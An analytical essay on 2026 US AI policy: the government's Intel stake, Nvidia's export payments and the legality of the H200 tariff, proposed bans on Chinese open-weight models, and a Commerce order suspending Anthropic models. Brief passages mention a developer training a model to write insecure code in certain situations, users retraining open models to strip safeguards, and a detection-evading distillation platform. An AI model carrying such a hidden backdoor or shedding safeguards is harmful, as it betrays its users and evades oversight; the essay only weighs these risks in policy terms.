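Suderman said Intel looked very much like a failing business in mid-2025. Its sales have since recovered. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) gives revenue of $16.5 billion and a profit of $3.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue from data-centre and AI products rose 78 percent in a year. Manufacturing revenue rose 58 percent to $6.7 billion, but that figure includes work for other parts of Intel, so it doesn't show whether the business has attracted outside customers. But Intel still lost $11.4 billion over the first nine months of the year, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026).

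Intel's shares fell by almost 30 percent on 30 October, after it forecast a weak fourth quarter. Claims Journal's *Intel Sued By Shareholders Following 29% Stock Plunge* (2026) reports that shareholders have sued the company for fraud, accusing it of hiding the effect of a long slowdown in personal computers. Even so, the shares closed at $57.40 on 27 November, nearly three times what the government paid. TechSpot values the government's stake at close to $25 billion, against $8.9 billion in payments. About $9 billion of that value comes from the Secure Enclave shares, which the government receives only as that programme runs. Since late August the government has been free to sell the other shares, but only in large public offerings.

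On the money alone, Suderman's phrase "getting little in return" has not held up. The evidence on the factories is mixed. Intel "canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity", according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026), and Tan now calls making more server processors an immediate priority. Intel once had too few orders and now has too little capacity, at least for its own products. This supports both the argument that the country needed more factories and the argument that buyers will pay for them without a government shareholder. Intel still maintains that it runs its own turnaround, even as federal support grows, according to *US backing grows, but Intel insists turnaround remains independently run* (Yu, 2026).

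A libertarian can also answer that a profit doesn't make the purchase right. The administration will find it easier to repeat a purchase that made money, and Trump had already said he planned more such deals.

### Paying to sell to China

The government held back Intel's grants until it got shares in the company. It also held back export licences from Nvidia and AMD until they agreed to pay it 15 percent of revenue from the H20 class of chips, and later 25 percent for the H200.

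In the headline and text of its article on the H200 decision, Reason described the payment as 25 percent of Nvidia's "profits", but later in the article called it a cut of sales. Trump's announcement hadn't specified which. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $40 to make, a quarter of the profit is $15, while a quarter of the price is $25, or more than 40 percent of the profit. In January 2026 the administration imposed a tariff on the chips' value, so describing the payment as a cut of sales is close to correct.

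Reason called the arrangement crony capitalism and warned that its effects would outlast this administration. It also thinks Nvidia should be able to sell to China, and for Nvidia a taxed sale is better than a banned one. The harm is more in the incentives the arrangement gives officials. An official who can sell exemptions from a ban has a reason to keep the ban, whatever it does for security, and to look for other things to ban.

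Supporters of strict controls also object to the payments, because a 25 percent payment from Nvidia does not make a chip any less useful to the Chinese army. Reason would drop the charge, but these supporters want to block the sale itself. A House bill, H.R. 6875, is closer to their position. It would generally forbid licences for certain chips to China and other named countries unless Congress passed a law approving each licence.

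### From export payment to import tariff

Reason's article suggested that the payment could be unconstitutional. The Export Clause of the Constitution reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its power over these chips, also forbids any fee "in connection with" an export licence application. The article doesn't mention this second obstacle, which may be the more serious one.

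The administration got around both by collecting the money when the chips enter the United States. Under the January 2026 rules, BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, so an H200 can't go straight from Taiwan to China. The importer pays a 25 percent tariff when the chip arrives for its laboratory test, and the government doesn't refund it when the chip goes on to China. Formally, Nvidia has paid an import duty and BIS has charged nothing for the licence.

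The administration relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorise tariffs, but observed that Section 232 authorises duties. Section 232 tariffs are therefore lawful in general, and the dispute is about whether this is one of them.

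Vivian Dong, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, thinks it plainly isn't. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, points out that the tariff exempts virtually every chip that stays in the United States, so it does almost nothing to reduce imports. The chips that are taxed enter only because BIS requires them to pass through the country. Dong adds that this requirement makes the Export Clause problem worse. Nvidia could ship the H20 straight from Taiwan, and some court decisions suggest that the clause covers only goods leaving the United States. By routing the H200 through the country, the administration made it an American export.

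The Congressional Research Service is more cautious. Courts have allowed general taxes that happen to fall on exporters, but have struck down taxes on things that always accompany an export, such as shipping documents and marine insurance. The chip tariff is somewhere between these. It helps the government's case that the tariff might cover a few chips for domestic use, and that an H200 made in the United States could be exported to China without the tariff applying. But the tariff falls on the chips largely because they are going abroad. The government could call it a charge for a service, such as the security review, but courts are less likely to accept that when the amount depends on the value of the goods. Dong's reading of the purpose seems right, since Trump said that he wanted Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something". It is less certain that a court would look past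 the tariff's form to its purpose.

A court may never rule on the payments, because the companies making them, Nvidia and AMD, could be refused licences if they sued and won. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision on the fee ban as of March 2026. In the one case it describes, two Nvidia shareholders asked a Delaware state court for access to company records, but did not ask it to cancel the arrangement. Dong lists others who might be able to sue, including cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, American buyers whose orders arrive late, and states such as California that collect less tax when Nvidia's profits fall. Some of them would be challenging the licences as much as the payments, so if they won, the sales that Reason wants to allow could end.

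### What the tariff costs at home

Reason's H200 article also condemned the "tit-for-tat protectionist measures" of both countries. The 25 percent tariff on Nvidia's chips is a weak example of such measures, because it exempts chips for American data centres, which buy more of them than anyone. An American company building a data centre to train AI models therefore pays no more for its H200s than before. The proclamation also exempts chips for start-ups, research, repairs, consumer products, civilian industry and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add further exemptions.

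Gibson Dunn's legal alert *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) explains that companies that import the chips, build them into servers in the United States and sell the servers abroad get no exemption from the tariff and no refund. The tariff adds $50,000 to a server containing $200,000 worth of these chips. A competitor that assembles the same server outside the United States for the same foreign customer doesn't pay it. The firm concludes that the tariff could discourage companies from making complex electronics in the United States, the opposite of what the administration wants from its chip policy. It also expects only a handful of companies to manage the paperwork for the new licences, and Beijing has been discouraging purchases, so the US government may not collect much in return.

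In January 2026 the United States agreed to lower chip tariffs for Taiwanese companies that expand their American production, and Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has reportedly said that the administration wants to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and that Taiwan could otherwise face tariffs of up to 100 percent. Without exemptions like those in the January proclamation, a tariff that high would raise costs for the American AI companies that the policy is supposed to help.

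## Rivalry with China as a reason to restrict AI at home

In July 2026 the argument in Washington turned from export controls and licence payments, which govern what American companies may sell, to what Americans may run on their own computers. On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, it scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than its rivals. The Trump administration considered banning American companies from running Chinese models.

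Petti responded in Reason on 19 November, arguing that right-leaning China hawks and the left-leaning AI safety movement had joined forces to "stamp out the freedom to choose" between open-weight models and the closed ones that OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own servers.

### Petti's case for open-weight models

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. Petti reports that such models handle about 80 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that matches requests to AI models. That shows demand, but OpenRouter's customers shop around, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Open-Weight* (Wolfe, 2026) cites news reports that Mozilla's chief technology officer moved much of his daily work to Kimi K3 within days of its launch, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models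 to cut costs.

Petti also cites the US government's attempt in the early 1990s to classify encryption as military technology and stop Americans from "exporting" it over the internet, which it had largely given up by 2000. The comparison with AI works well for enforcement, because people can copy both kinds of software endlessly. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The comparison works less well for harm, because encryption mostly protects its user, while a capable AI model can also help its user attack someone else.

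Petti's other precedent is from 2001, when a Microsoft executive called open-source software an "intellectual-property destroyer". Microsoft has since changed sides, and in July 2026 it signed an open letter, promoted by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that defended open-weight models. In Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Michele Catasta of the software company Replit, another signatory, said a ban would "create an awful precedent". The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* points out that many signatories have money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many of the letter's backers want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic.

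### What the proposals would do

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the harshest proposal, a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, before Kimi K3 came out. He did so in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. Downloading a Chinese model would plausibly count as an import, and the penalty could be up to 20 years in prison. Reason had already objected to this kind of law in the debate over TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. It argued that a ban would silence 94 million American users, that officials shouldn't be able to end the argument by invoking national security, and that China itself blocks the app.

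The officials and executives whom Petti names in 2026 want different things. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that "open source is not open season on American IP". According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he said that sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses to Chinese companies that copy American models. Petti's article instead cites Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio for attacking Huang over his links to China, both before and after Huang resigned from Nvidia in November. Those attacks may have weakened the strongest defender of open models, but they don't show that either Bessent or Rubio wants to stop Americans from running open models.

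Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting a ban on open-weight AI and said a ban "would not address my most serious national security concerns". He instead asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

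| Proposal | Effect on an American company running Kimi K3 on its own computers |
| --- | --- |
| Hawley's bill, January 2025 | Downloading it could be a crime |
| Ban considered in July 2026 | Forbidden |
| Bans on particular models | Forbidden if the government names K3 |
| Entity List | Restricts what Americans supply to Moonshot, not use of the model |
| Mandatory testing | Depends on whether K3 passes, and on what happens if Moonshot refuses the test |
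| November 2026 chip rule | None |

Testing is the hard case. Moonshot is in China, so if it refused to submit a model, an American regulator could act only against the American companies that host or run the model. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. A careful tester would have to assume that they will, so an open model could fail a test that an equally capable closed model would pass. Masnick (2026) similarly complains in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic's conditions would remove what makes open models good. Just Security openly accepts this consequence and would make access to the American market depend on passing. Petti is therefore right that testing could take some models off company computers, but a test that most models pass would be much less restrictive than a ban.

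None of this had produced a general ban by the autumn. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban particular models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for copying and was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

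### The case against Chinese models

CEPA's *AI confusion* reduces the argument for a ban to the claims that Chinese companies built the models with stolen American technology and that the models are a security risk.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's models, used a platform designed to avoid detection, and rented export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. CEPA notes that this kind of training, called distillation, is standard practice in the industry, so the complaint is about doing it without permission and on a huge scale. If Kratsios is right, Anthropic has a serious grievance. But forbidding Americans to run K3 is an odd remedy, because Moonshot already gives the weights away. Anthropic has a more direct remedy in the new safeguards Zhou describes, which stop users from editing a conversation's history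 to extract the model's reasoning.

Running a model locally affects each security worry differently. Exposure of private data is the easiest to deal with. The China specialist Samm Sacks, quoted in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, says the important question is "who owns and operates" the server. *China's AI Heist*, which is about countering Chinese copying, also acknowledges that local models can work without sending data to a remote server. A company worried about its data could run K3 on its own machines instead of using Moonshot's app.

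Censorship remains in DeepSeek's model when people download its weights. Lawfare describes how the model avoids subjects that the Chinese state considers sensitive. A skilled user can retrain an open model to discuss them, though most people won't. Even so, banning the model in response to Chinese censorship would restrict what Americans can read.

Sabotage is the hardest worry to dismiss. A developer could in principle train a model to write insecure code in certain situations, and a company can't find that by reading the weights. Keeping the model on a private server doesn't help if its code goes into the company's products. This is a good reason to keep untested Chinese models out of power grids and weapons systems, but a much weaker reason to stop a shop from using one to sort its email.

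Another concern is military use. Wolfe quotes a Reuters report that Washington hopes to "starve China of resources" for building AI that could bring "military or economic dominance". That goal may or may not justify chip controls, but a ban on American users would leave the Chinese army with the same models.

Amodei's main worry about open models doesn't depend on China. He wrote that developers can't easily monitor how people use them and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Both points apply equally to Meta's open models and Moonshot's. Petti's headline calls China an "excuse". That may be true for some of the hawks, but Amodei states his other reasons openly.

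### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The government's most drastic restriction on AI at home came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to that model and to Mythos 5 "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's description of the order, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Rozenshtein calls the order's legal basis plausible but the facts murky. Export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so such a rule can apply to a company's own foreign employees.

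Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models to everyone for 18 days. The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the weaknesses it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too.

*The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (Brown, 2026), Reason's first response to the order, said it looked like "payback". Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That history makes retaliation plausible, but the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, as it would have done if its concern was real. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) takes the reversal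 as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reported Fable 5's return on 1 July.

The order is a poor example of rivalry with China because it excluded British and Japanese users along with Chinese ones. It better illustrates Petti's point about encryption, since a rule about exports cut off every American user of a product.

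In November, Amodei proposed letting the government block models that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public". Akintola (2026) replied in Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Wants the Government To Decide* that Amodei had "a short memory", because the administration had already blocked his own company's models arbitrarily and in secret. Amodei could answer that the order shows the government already has this power, without the "well-defined administrative process" he wants the law to require. Whether such a process would restrain a hostile administration depends on how the law is written, and Akintola notes that Amodei hasn't defined unacceptable risk.

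### Reason's own use of the race

Reason's writers object when officials use competition with China to justify restrictions, but some of them also invoke that competition in their own arguments. Nicastro has defended chip exports as a way to achieve American "dominance" in AI. Bailey's 2025 article on DeepSeek took up the comparison with Sputnik. In August 2026, Wolfe wrote that "the AI arms race heats up" as Washington prepared to make other countries choose between its AI coalition and Beijing's. Wolfe suggested that the United States might do better by "beating China at their own game", meaning open models.

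Reason relies less on rivalry with China when arguing against AI safety laws. In *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, Nicastro (2025) reported others' view that a patchwork of state rules could make the United States lose its lead over "geopolitical adversaries". The magazine's main arguments in 2026 were different. In *Half the public wants to pause AI*, Ibrahim (2026) asked why regulators would measure catastrophic risk better than AI companies, which struggle to do it themselves. In September, Petti argued in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that safety rules would leave the technology with "an unaccountable monopoly".

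*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects the common charge that the big labs invented the danger to shut out competitors. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is a good reply to people who doubt the labs' sincerity, and Robby Soave made much the same point in Reason's *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026). But Petti thinks the believers are sincere, and sincere people can still write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

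Reason does not appeal openly to the race with China, but its allies do. Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that European and state regulation would undercut the effort to stay ahead of China "in the race for global AI supremacy".

### Can the race count against regulation but not for controls?

Some critics reject the idea of a race with China. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that companies compete in AI, not countries, and that there is no finish line. This view suits a libertarian magazine, since customers in both countries gain when companies compete. It is less convincing if AI systems soon start to build their successors, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think the United States should cooperate with China. Cooperation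 avoids the dangers of racing, but an agreement to slow down would need inspectors who can see what large data centres are doing, and Petti has called international control of advanced computers dystopian.

Those who accept the rivalry framing can consistently oppose such restrictions by arguing that the American lead matters and that freedom produced it. The R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* makes this argument, saying that China's leaders are too afraid of open inquiry to enjoy the same benefits. On this view, safety laws and chip controls both interfere with the freedom that produces the lead.

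Safety laws slow American companies, while chip controls are meant to slow Chinese ones, so both affect the American lead. Anyone who opposes safety laws because they shrink that lead has to explain why chip controls don't increase it. Amodei's position is at least coherent, because tighter chip controls would give American labs more time to slow down without falling behind. Reason has to reply that the controls backfire by strengthening Chinese suppliers, but the evidence from Huawei is mostly against that so far.

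Reason's position on bans at home holds up much better under the same test. Stopping an American company from running Kimi K3 takes nothing from Moonshot's engineers and makes the American company pay more for its AI. A hawk who cares only about the lead should want Americans to use the cheapest good model they can get, unless the risk of sabotage outweighs the savings.
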